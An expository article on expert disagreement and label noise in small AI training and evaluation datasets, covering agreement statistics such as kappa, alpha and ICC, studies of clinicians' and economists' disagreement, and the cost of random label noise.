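# Expert Disagreement and Label Noise in Small Datasets for Contested Domains

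## Small expert datasets and how agreement is measured

Expert disagreement is the variation in the answers that qualified people give to the same case. In contested domains, such as clinical judgment, law or policy advice, experts regularly disagree and no outside test settles who is right. Developers of AI systems for these fields train and test them on recorded expert judgments, and often have only a few dozen to a few thousand. In a dataset that small, one expert's habits can noticeably affect what a system learns, and a handful of disputed cases can change its test score.

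In a well-known example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, read the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and sorted them into four classes: certain multiple sclerosis, probable, possible, and "doubtful, unlikely, or definitely not". *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reports that they chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%. They chose opposite extremes for four patients. The New Orleans neurologist called one of these a certain case and put the other three in the lowest class, and the Winnipeg neurologist did the reverse. Much of the disagreement arose because the Winnipeg neurologist, who had also examined the patients in person, called more of them certain cases (84, compared with 44 for the New Orleans neurologist).

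Each of those diagnoses is an expert label. A label can be a category, as here, or a score, a preference between two answers, or an example answer written out in full. Developers use labels at more than one stage of building an AI system. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as legal questions with lawyers' answers. They may also collect preference data, for which an expert reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Further training then pushes the model towards the preferred kind of answer. Finally, developers keep some cases back as a test set, with the experts' labels as the answer key.

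Expert disagreement affects both training and testing. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) describes a skin-cancer tool trained once on a single dermatologist's labels and once on the consensus of several. The two versions found the same patterns in only 55.5% of test images. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye (2024) sorted test cases by how far a panel of three dermatologists agreed. In one group of patients, the AI's top three diagnoses included the reference diagnosis in 82% of cases where the panel was unanimous and 63% of cases where all three members differed. For human dermatologists, the figure fell from 92% to 62%. A system's or doctor's score therefore depends a good deal on how many disputed cases the test contains.

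Expert datasets are small because specialists are expensive, few have long experience, and some cases are rare. If a case takes ten minutes to judge, three experts need a total of 500 hours to label 1,000 cases. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) recruited six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years in the field, to judge 270 images of skin lesions. For each diagnosis, they wanted at least ten images that image-recognition systems had got wrong, but they found only five for one diagnosis and three for another.

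### What a thousand examples can do

A set of this size can still change how a language model answers. The best-known early demonstration is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned Meta's pretrained 65-billion-parameter model, LLaMa, on exactly 1,000 prompts with one response each. The researchers selected 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for story writing, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose varied prompts but deliberately kept the responses similar in style, all in the manner of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for example, they dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. In the responses they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it.

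Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other systems as of April 2023. They rated LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In follow-up experiments, ChatGPT graded a smaller model's responses on a six-point scale. Filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point, while training on up to sixteen times as many examples brought no visible gain.

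Zhou and colleagues saw these results as support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the later training that fits a model to its users, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, fine-tuning mostly selects a style of answering the model already learned in pretraining, and a small dataset is enough to do this. Other researchers dispute the hypothesis.

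LIMA reports that writing such examples takes a great deal of mental effort and is hard to scale, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could still draw a weak response from the model. One team gave LIMA's whole set a uniform style, but in a contested domain, several lawyers or physicians who write a thousand answers will differ in substance as well as in tone. How to handle those differences depends in part on how large they are.

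### Raw agreement, chance and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, P, the share of cases that two experts label the same way. The disagreement rate, D, is 1 − P. For the two neurologists, P is 0.43 and D is 0.57.

Raw agreement is easy to read, but people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, gives the example of two raters who each call 10% of patients depressed without regard to the patients. They can expect to agree on 82% of them, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa (κ), which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this part:

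κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

E is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their own overall frequency for each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose that two clinicians read the same 50 files and decide for each patient whether to refer him or her to a specialist.

| | Second clinician: refer | Second clinician: do not refer | Total |
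|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: refer | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| First clinician: do not refer | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 26 | 24 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 files, so P = 0.80. The first clinician refers 24 of the 50 patients and the second refers 26. By chance, they would both refer a patient with probability 0.48 × 0.52, about 0.25, and both decline with probability 0.52 × 0.48, also about 0.25, so E = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

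The 0.60 is an estimate from 50 files, and a different 50 could have given a different value. Its standard error is usually approximated as √[P(1 − P) / (n(1 − E)²)], where n is the number of cases. Here that is √[0.16 / (50 × 0.25)], or 0.113. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.38 to 0.82. The most widely used verbal scale labels the lower end "fair" and the upper end "almost perfect", so 50 cases barely narrow down the level of agreement.

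McHugh's tutorial on kappa gives a larger example, in which 222 observations and a kappa of 0.85 produce an interval from 0.78 to 0.92. Her rule of thumb is to use at least 30 comparisons. With the clinicians' proportions, 30 files would give an interval from 0.31 to 0.89. The width shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so it takes 200 files to halve the clinicians' original interval and 1,000 to reduce it to about 0.05 on either side. Raw agreement has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues used 50 shared items to measure agreement among the people who compared LIMA's answers. Agreement was 82% between crowd workers and 78% between the researchers themselves, with half a point given when only one of the two called a tie. With 50 items, each figure is uncertain by around 11 points either way, which is too much to tell the two groups apart.

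Such an interval also accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, so it applies only to the same two clinicians rating similar files. A third clinician might disagree with both, and having the original two rate more files would not reveal that.

### Rare categories

In the first table, each clinician refers about half the patients. In the next example, referral is rare and the ten disagreements are unchanged.

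| | Second clinician: refer | Second clinician: do not refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: refer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First clinician: do not refer | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| Total | 8 | 42 | 50 |

Raw agreement is still 0.80, but two people who seldom refer anyone will mostly agree by chance, so E rises to 0.12 × 0.16 + 0.88 × 0.84 = 0.76. Kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.17. The same formula gives a confidence interval of −0.29 to 0.63, though the formula is rough with only two joint referrals.

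Hallgren calls this the prevalence problem and regards the low values as unrepresentative of how well the raters agree. McHugh cites a laboratory study in which human and automated checks of samples agreed 94.2% of the time but kappa was only 0.555, and she doubts that a laboratory director could tell from those figures whether the readings were good enough. The low kappa in the second table is still informative, because the clinicians rarely agreed on whom to refer. At least one wanted to refer 12 patients, but both wanted to refer only 2 of them, compared with 20 out of 30 in the first table. A system that has to learn whom to refer would have very few agreed referrals to learn from, which the raw agreement of 80% conceals. Kappa is a poor guide for comparing two datasets in which the category has different frequencies, because the rarer category will tend to look more disputed even if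 the experts are equally careful.

Other features of a dataset also affect kappa. Hallgren notes that kappa tends to be too high when raters use the categories at very different rates, as the neurologists did, and that no single variant of the statistic corrects for both this bias and prevalence. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) adds that kappa is affected when ratings are not independent, as when experts confer before they label. Kappa depends on how fine the categories are, too. The neurologists' full table gives a kappa of 0.21. If "certain" is merged with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful", the same ratings show agreement on 74% of patients and a kappa of 0.41. Weighted kappa instead keeps all four ordered categories and gives partial credit for near misses. If a paper prints the full table along with kappa, readers can make these checks themselves.

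### Panels, gaps and scores

Cohen's kappa applies to exactly two raters. For larger groups, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each case. If four of six dermatologists call a lesion a melanoma and two call it a mole, 6 of the 15 pairs agree on melanoma and 1 agrees on mole, so agreement on that lesion is 7/15, or 0.47. The average over all lesions replaces P in the formula, and E is calculated from each category's share of all the raters' labels. Strictly, Fleiss' kappa assumes a new sample of raters for every case. For a fixed panel that judges every case, Hallgren points to Light's method, which averages Cohen's kappa over all pairs of raters. Researchers do not always follow this distinction, and Cino and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa for their panel of six.

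Expert datasets often have gaps, because a busy specialist labels some of the cases and skips the rest. Krippendorff's alpha (α) allows for that. It turns the calculation round and starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It also works with categories, rankings or numerical scores, because the researcher can choose how much weight to give a disagreement of a given size. For the two tables of referrals, alpha is 0.60 and 0.18, so a rare category lowers alpha much as it lowers kappa.

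When experts give scores, say from 1 to 10 for the quality of a legal memo, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the memos. Suppose the memos account for a variance of 4, differences in the graders' severity for 1, and everything else for 3. The ICC for absolute agreement is then 4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.50. This version suits cases where the score itself matters. A researcher who cares only about the ranking of the memos can leave out the graders' severity and use the ICC for consistency, which is 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57. Researchers also choose whether to report the ICC for one grader's score or for the average of several, which is usually more reliable. Hallgren complains that many researchers do not report which version they used, and without that a reader cannot interpret the number.

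Just as a rare category can lower measured agreement, a lack of variation among the subjects being rated can lower the ICC. Hallgren describes raters who score therapists for empathy, first at a community clinic with a broad mix of therapists and then at a university clinic where all are thoroughly trained and nearly all scores are 4 or 5 out of 5. The raters may be just as careful at both clinics, but the ICC is lower at the second because the therapists differ less. In the memo example, cutting the variance of the memos from 4 to 1 lowers the ICC for absolute agreement from 0.50 to 0.20, with no change in the graders.

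### Verbal bands and correctness

Papers often describe kappa values in words, mostly taken from Landis and Koch: below 0 is "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced these labels to discuss the two neurologists and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". The neurologists' kappa is 0.208, between the top of "slight" and the bottom of "fair", and its confidence interval, from 0.10 to 0.32, covers much of both ranges.

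Cutoffs for acceptable agreement vary. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of blood-flow readings, compares the Landis and Koch bands with McHugh's stricter ones. A kappa of 0.55 is "moderate" under Landis and Koch but "weak" under McHugh. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, suggested discounting conclusions from variables with an alpha below 0.67 and treating those between 0.67 and 0.80 as tentative. Hallgren reports that Krippendorff based these limits on his own work in content analysis and expected acceptable values to vary with the method and the question. The statistical notes *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* similarly explain that how much agreement is good depends on how the assessment will be used. A kappa of 0.5 might be enough for sorting memos into a reading order but worryingly low for deciding whether to operate.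 The bands are even less useful in contested domains, where a low value may accurately reflect disagreement in the field.

Agreement measures reliability, and raters who share a mistaken rule can be perfectly reliable, so a high value does not show that the experts are right. McHugh confuses reliability with correctness when she reads 80% agreement between two raters as meaning that 20% of the data are wrong. If there is a correct yes-or-no answer, each disagreement contains one wrong label out of two, so 10% of the labels are wrong, plus an unknown number from cases in which both raters made the same mistake. If there is no correct answer, the calculation is meaningless. She herself quotes Cohen's remark that in the typical situation "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

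Examining tissue under a microscope can show whether a skin lesion diagnosis is correct, so dermatology offers a chance to compare experts' agreement with their accuracy. Cino and colleagues showed six dermatologists 80 images that every one of their image-recognition networks had classified correctly and 190 that the networks had persistently got wrong. On the easy images, Fleiss' kappa among the dermatologists was 0.456, and their majority diagnosis matched the dataset's reference labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. On the difficult images, agreement among the dermatologists fell to 0.275, but the match between their majority and the reference labels fell much further, to 0.08. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, and the way the researchers chose the images probably widened the gap, because an image with a mistaken reference label would look like an error by every network and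 could easily end up in the difficult group. Even so, the dermatologists still agreed with one another a fair amount on images where their majority matched the reference labels hardly better than chance. Law and policy advice have no equivalent test of the majority's opinion, so the same pattern could go unnoticed there.

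## Error, missing information and differences of principle

In the referral example, two clinicians disagreed on 10 of 50 files. For each of these files, the table of labels contains one "refer" and one "do not refer", but not the reason for the disagreement. On one file, a clinician may have overlooked an abnormal test result. Another file may omit whether the patient lives alone, and each clinician may have assumed a different answer. On a third, both may have put the risk of serious illness at 15% but applied different standards, with one referring patients at a risk of 10% and the other at 20%.

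Checking the labels or collecting more of them helps with labeling errors, and a fuller case file helps with missing information. Neither remedy resolves a difference in standards, the only one of the three causes that counts as principled disagreement. Someone has to choose one standard or find a way to keep both.

### Testing for each cause

One way to look for slips is to give the same expert the same case again after some weeks. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 studies of physicians' decisions, including a survey in which surgeons judged 19 test cases twice. On 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed.

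Such reversals would produce some disagreement between surgeons even if they all had the same standards. If every surgeon had the same probability p of recommending an operation in a given case, each would reverse their own answer with probability 2p(1 − p), and two surgeons would disagree with the same probability. On eight of the 19 cases, the majority answer had less than 70% support. If surgeons had two answers to choose from, a random pair would disagree on such a case more than 42% of the time. Only four cases had a reversal rate of 30% or more. On at least four of the eight, then, surgeons disagreed with each other considerably more often than they reversed their own answers, so some of their disagreement was stable.

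Asking an expert the same question again does not reveal mistakes that the expert makes every time, such as misremembering a guideline. Experts may also remember their first answer and repeat it. A changed answer is not always a mistake either, because a clinician who finds a case evenly balanced may reasonably give either answer.

To test for missing information, a researcher can supply the missing fact and ask the clinicians to label the case again. If they agree once they know that the patient lives alone, the missing information probably caused their disagreement. But a new fact can make the case so clear that a difference in standards no longer shows. If a test result raises the patient's risk to 40%, both clinicians will refer the patient, but they will still disagree about the next patient with a risk of 15%. The researcher also has to know which fact is missing and be able to obtain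 it, which is sometimes impossible because nobody has it.

Information can be missing from the labelling instructions as well as from the case. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) had four psychology students rate chatbots' replies to a simulated user who was becoming psychotic. The students had to flag the first reply in which a chatbot recommended ending the conversation and seeking professional help. Their agreement was very low, with an alpha of 0.17, because some counted any recommendation of treatment and others looked for explicit advice to stop using the chatbot. The researchers split the flag in two, and two coders relabelled a sample of the replies. Kappa was 0.90 for advice to stop using the chatbot and 0.68 for any recommendation of professional help. Alpha for four raters and kappa for two are not directly comparable, but the improvement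 is far too large for that to explain. The new definitions clarified what the label meant without addressing whether a chatbot should tell such a user to leave.

Asking experts to state their standards is the obvious way to test whether those standards differ, but the answers can mislead. Experts may construct a reason after the fact, and two who both say they refer when the risk is "substantial" may draw the line in different places. A more demanding test is to have experts write down their standards first, then check whether those standards predict their labels on new cases. Even this test can miss a standard that an expert applies quite consistently but cannot put into words.

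### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) classify variation in judgment by its statistical structure. System noise is the variation between professionals who judge the same case, and it has two parts. Level noise is the difference between experts' averages, as when one judge gives longer sentences on average than another. Pattern noise is the variation that remains after removing those averages, and it depends on the particular combination of expert and case. Some of it is stable, and the rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure.

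Dlugos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram. That habit is stable pattern noise. If the same doctor diagnoses a muscle strain because the clinic is running late, that is occasion noise.

Each kind of noise is expressed as a standard deviation, so the squares add up, as *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a guide for radiation oncologists, sets out:

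system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In the earlier example of legal memos, the graders' severity had a variance of 1, and everything else except differences between the memos themselves had a variance of 3. Level noise is then 1 point, pattern noise is √3, or about 1.7 points, and system noise is 2 points. To separate pattern noise into occasion noise and stable pattern noise, the graders would have to mark the same memos again. Suppose the difference between a grader's two marks for a memo has a variance of 2. Each mark contributes its own occasion noise to that difference, so occasion noise has a variance of 1, which leaves 2 of the 3 for stable pattern noise.

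Each of the three causes can produce more than one of these kinds of noise. Slips mostly appear as occasion noise, but a mistaken rule produces stable errors. A difference in standards can appear as level noise if one expert is stricter about everything, or as stable pattern noise if the expert is stricter only about certain things. Missing information can produce either kind of pattern noise, depending on whether an expert fills the gap in the same way each time.

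Kahneman and colleagues use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments that should be identical. Calling expert disagreement noise therefore assumes that the experts' judgments should be identical, which is often in dispute in a contested domain.

### Physicians grading chatbot responses

HealthBench is OpenAI's dataset for testing how well chatbots answer health questions. In one part of it, physicians decide whether a chatbot's response meets a stated criterion, such as one about emergency referrals or about asking the user for missing details. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of one response and one of 34 criteria. Nearly all cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

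Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that divides the variance of the labels between the physician, the criterion and a residual.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians' share is level noise, meaning differences in their average pass rates. Its standard deviation is about 0.07, so a typical physician's pass rate is about 7 percentage points above or below the average. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

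They interpret the whole residual as pattern noise and occasion noise. This goes too far, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose that one response plainly meets a criterion, another plainly fails it, and both physicians agree each time. The labels differ between the responses, and since neither the physician nor the criterion explains the difference, it becomes part of the residual even though the physicians agreed.

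The disagreement rate gives a better estimate. If a "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, two labels for the same case have a variance of ½ when they differ and 0 when they match, so the average variance within a case is half the pairwise disagreement rate. Borgohain and Mariathas put that rate at 0.22, which gives a variance of 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement of every kind therefore accounts for about 61% of the variance. Subtracting 0.004 for level noise leaves just under 60% for pattern and occasion noise together. The other 0.04 or so of the residual comes from real differences between cases that the graders recognised and agreed on.

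Pattern and occasion noise are still many times larger than level noise. At least some of this noise seems to be stable. Borgohain and Mariathas report that when they added a term for physicians who are strict on particular criteria, the criterion's own share of the variance fell by half. If the new term absorbed that half, it accounts for about 8% of the variance, more than three times as much as general leniency. Physicians with different standards on specific matters would produce such a pattern. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the remainder is occasion noise, but it could be a lot. In a study the paper cites, pathologists who saw a breast biopsy a second time repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline finding.

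HealthBench also offers some evidence about missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had agreed in a separate exercise on whether the conversation involved uncertainty and of what type. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the uncertainty was reducible, because the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, and on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. Where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, they split on 13.4% of cases, an odds ratio of 1.01 relative to no uncertainty (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

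Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling gaps in the conversations would reduce disagreement. This is plausible, but they compared different conversations and never supplied a missing fact to see whether the graders changed their minds. Unclear conversations may also come with criteria that are harder to grade, and the reported comparison does not adjust for the criterion. The criteria about asking for context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%. In any case, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

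None of the uncertainty categories recorded disagreement about standards, which is distinct from uncertainty about medical facts. The result for medical ambiguity is therefore not evidence that physicians seldom disagree on principle. Physicians can agree both that the medical evidence is unsettled and that a good response should admit it, and criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement rate, 19.2%.

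### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) make the case for principled disagreement much more directly in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, varying the problem's severity and how openly the user described it. Four language models each answered every message, giving 360 responses. Three psychiatrists rated each response on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm, using five-point scales with a written description of every level.

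The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then rated the responses independently, without knowing which model had written each one. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes.

Agreement was poor on every factor. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for active listening. Ratings differed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation between raters of 0.60 points, and least on responses about ADHD, at 0.46. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), but it is based on 36 responses of each type and compares two groups near opposite ends of a ranking of ten.

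The boundaries factor measures how clearly a response states the chatbot's limits and advises professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2, while Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low.

A steady difference in severity between raters can by itself make alpha negative. If one rater gives every response a 2 and another gives every response a 4, the two labels for any response always differ, but two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ only about half the time. Alpha is then roughly 1 − 1/0.5, or −1, even though the raters' scores never move in opposite directions. The small positive ICC on boundaries suggests that the psychiatrists' scores had a very slight tendency to rise and fall together. The paper also stresses that when Rater A gave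 a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but this adds little because Rater C gave a 2 to nearly everything.

In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and tended to pass responses that avoided it. Rater B could fail a safe reply if it was so cold that the user would close the chat and not seek help. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know. Rater C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues argue that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that more calibration would not reconcile them.

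Their explanation fits the boundaries scores well, but a fault in the scale could also explain them. The description of level 2 combines the lack of a disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so a response that lacks a disclaimer but doesn't overstep has no obvious place on the scale. Rater C may have read "no disclaimer" literally and given a 2, while Rater A may have judged the response as a whole. The disagreement would then come partly from unclear instructions, as it did with the psychology students' flag.

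The harm scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of Rater C. On the printed scales, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, but the paper treats high scores as signs of greater harm. It concludes from Rater C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 that this psychiatrist saw the responses as the most dangerous. If the raters followed the printed scales, Rater C saw the least danger, and was the strictest on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm. That would be a less consistent philosophy than the one the paper describes.

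### Why the two studies differ

The two studies seem to conflict partly because their statistics measure different things. Individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench, while the psychiatrists' personal standards appeared to dominate their ratings. The 2.4% reflects only how lenient each physician is overall and rises with disagreement, whereas an ICC for agreement reflects every kind of disagreement and falls as disagreement grows. Borgohain and Mariathas confuse the two when they contrast their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another study. The comparable figure for HealthBench is about 1 − 0.11/0.18, or 0.39, which is higher than the psychiatrists' ICC on any factor but still low.

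Level noise does differ a good deal between the psychiatrists' scores and HealthBench. The psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, which is a standard deviation of 0.9 points, or 23% of the scale's range. The figure for HealthBench is 7%.

The format probably explains some of this. Asking whether a response meets a specific criterion leaves less room for raters to be harsh or lenient than asking them to score empathy on a scale. Fewer levels may help too. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how experts evaluate answers to clinical questions, merged a five-point scale into three points because the intermediate option "partially agree" added variability without being useful. But a yes-or-no format can also magnify a difference between raters. If the psychiatrists had only judged whether each response scored at least 3 on boundaries, Rater A would have passed essentially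 all the responses and Rater C would have failed at least 92%. With the pass mark at 2, they would have agreed almost every time.

The number and choice of experts also matter. One unusual rater can dominate a result from three experts but hardly affects an average of 186. Jafari and colleagues also deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks. Even a random sample of three would be too small to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.9 from three people has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 5.7 points, on a scale that spans only 4 points.

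Low agreement also occurs beyond this trio. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each transcript of a simulated counselling session, and the ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five scales. It was 0.03 on the fifth, which covered how the counsellor handled a client's resistance to change. The experts found that the simulated clients hardly resisted, which left little to rate.

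Jafari and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof. Its three raters are enough to prove that trained psychiatrists can disagree widely after a calibration session, but not that the disagreement is irreducible, which would require it to survive the tests described above. The paper acknowledges that no psychiatrist rated a response twice, so the amount of occasion noise is unknown. Nobody revised the boundaries scale and repeated the ratings. One psychiatrist also explained that "I might imagine a different person than you do," since the raters lacked information about the users.

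More preparation can raise agreement on similar material. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) used 40 hours to calibrate experts and 15 to train reviewers to label chatbots' counselling replies. In the second round of training, the reviewers' average kappa was about 0.65, and their agreement was 4.6 percentage points higher than in the first. But they were learning to match a reference set of answers, and the final panel kept only six of them. Such training may remove misunderstandings, or it may teach people to set aside their own standards. Jafari and colleagues chose a short session partly to avoid the second effect.

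### Forecasts and values in policy advice

In policy advice, two experts can give the same label for different reasons. Suppose a minister asks three advisers whether to raise the minimum wage in a town with 1,000 low-paid workers. Each worker who keeps a job will earn $1,000 more a year. Each adviser forecasts how many jobs the town will lose and puts a cost on each lost job.

| Adviser | Jobs lost | Cost of each lost job | Total cost | Total gain | Advice |
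|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $990,000 | Raise |
| Bell | 10 | $150,000 | $1,500,000 | $990,000 | Do not raise |
| Cole | 30 | $50,000 | $1,500,000 | $970,000 | Do not raise |

Bell and Cole give the same advice for different reasons. Bell shares Ames's forecast but gives more weight to unemployment, while Cole shares Ames's weights but expects more job losses. If a convincing new study puts the loss at 10 jobs, Cole will change sides and Bell will not. If it puts the loss at 5, Bell will change sides too, because the cost falls to $750,000 and the gain rises to $995,000. All three will then agree, although Bell still has different values from the others. The minister could separate the causes of disagreement reliably by asking each adviser for a forecast and for a recommendation at several assumed levels of job loss.

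In *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997) report data of this kind on economists. They surveyed specialists at leading American universities in 1996 and received replies from 65 labour economists and 69 public-finance economists. Respondents rated policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), estimated quantities such as the effect of the minimum wage on employment, and answered general questions about values, for example on redistribution and individual responsibility.

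Opinions on policy were about as spread out as they could be without splitting into two camps. The median standard deviation was 28.5 points among labour economists and 29.3 among public-finance economists, compared with 28.9 for an even spread over the whole scale. At least three-quarters of respondents were on the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a higher petrol tax. Respondents' positions were more closely related to their values than to their economic estimates or their party. Most respondents would have been closer to Bell than to Cole.

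The survey leaves some doubt about how much more closely economists' policy views follow their values than their beliefs about the labour market. Fuchs and colleagues concede that their questions about values could be described as questions about general policy preferences, and an economist who favours redistribution in general would be expected to favour particular redistributive policies. A single number is also a crude measure of what someone believes about the labour market, which would weaken its apparent link with policy views. Respondents may also have understood some of the vaguer proposals differently, although Fuchs and colleagues doubt that this explains the split over the minimum wage.

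Researchers can also divide experts' disagreement about a forecast into parts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters about AI's future effects on the economy. The experts' forecasts differed mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. More information about the pace of progress would therefore not bring their forecasts much closer together.

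Some expert labels combine a forecast and a value judgment in one number. A social discount rate is the annual rate at which a government marks down future costs and benefits when it decides on a project. In the simplest theory, it is calculated as

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the forecast growth rate, η is how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and δ is pure time preference, or how much less a benefit counts just because it comes later. With η at 1, an adviser who expects 2% growth and sets δ at zero will recommend a discount rate of 2%, and so will one who expects 1% growth and sets δ at 1%. They disagree about both the economy and the moral importance of future people, but their entries in a dataset of recommended rates would be identical.

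Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked over 200 experts for these components separately and found that most do not follow the simple formula when they recommend a rate. The experts were divided on the ethical component. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018), the most common value for pure time preference was zero, but the mean was 1.1%. An earlier version of the paper reports that their recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10%. Even so, more than three-quarters found the median rate of 2% acceptable. Many experts who differ in principle could evidently accept the same rate, which their individual recommendations would not have shown.

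## What random label noise costs a small dataset

Random error is the easiest cause of disagreement to quantify. Suppose that every case has a correct yes-or-no label, and that each expert gets it wrong with the same probability η, regardless of the case or the other experts' labels. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced this model. Contested domains rarely fit it, but it is a useful baseline, and relaxing its assumptions one at a time shows which results depend on them.

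Angluin and Laird imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight from a training period in which staff search every traveller. If the searches never fail and some rule based on appearance is exactly right, the official can discard any rule that gets even one traveller wrong. But if a search misses even one smuggler, this method can discard the correct rule. With noisy labels like these, the official should instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

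### How noise weakens each label

A rule can disagree with a recorded label for two reasons. If the rule's true error rate is e, it is wrong about a correctly labelled case with probability e(1 − η), and right about a wrongly labelled case with probability (1 − e)η. Adding the two gives

measured error = η + (1 − 2η) × e

With η at 0.25, a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases has an expected measured error of 30%, and a rule that is wrong on 20% has an expected measured error of 35%. The better rule still has the lower measured error on average, but its lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) describes this kind of noise as only rescaling and shifting the error count. At η = 0.5, every rule has an expected measured error of 50%, and the labels carry no information.

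The measured error also varies by chance from sample to sample, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n labels. To see a lead of half the size just as clearly, a developer has to halve that variation, which takes four times as many labels. In general, noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². Turned round, this gives the effective sample size, the number of noise-free labels that would teach as much as the n noisy ones:

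effective sample size = n × (1 − 2η)²

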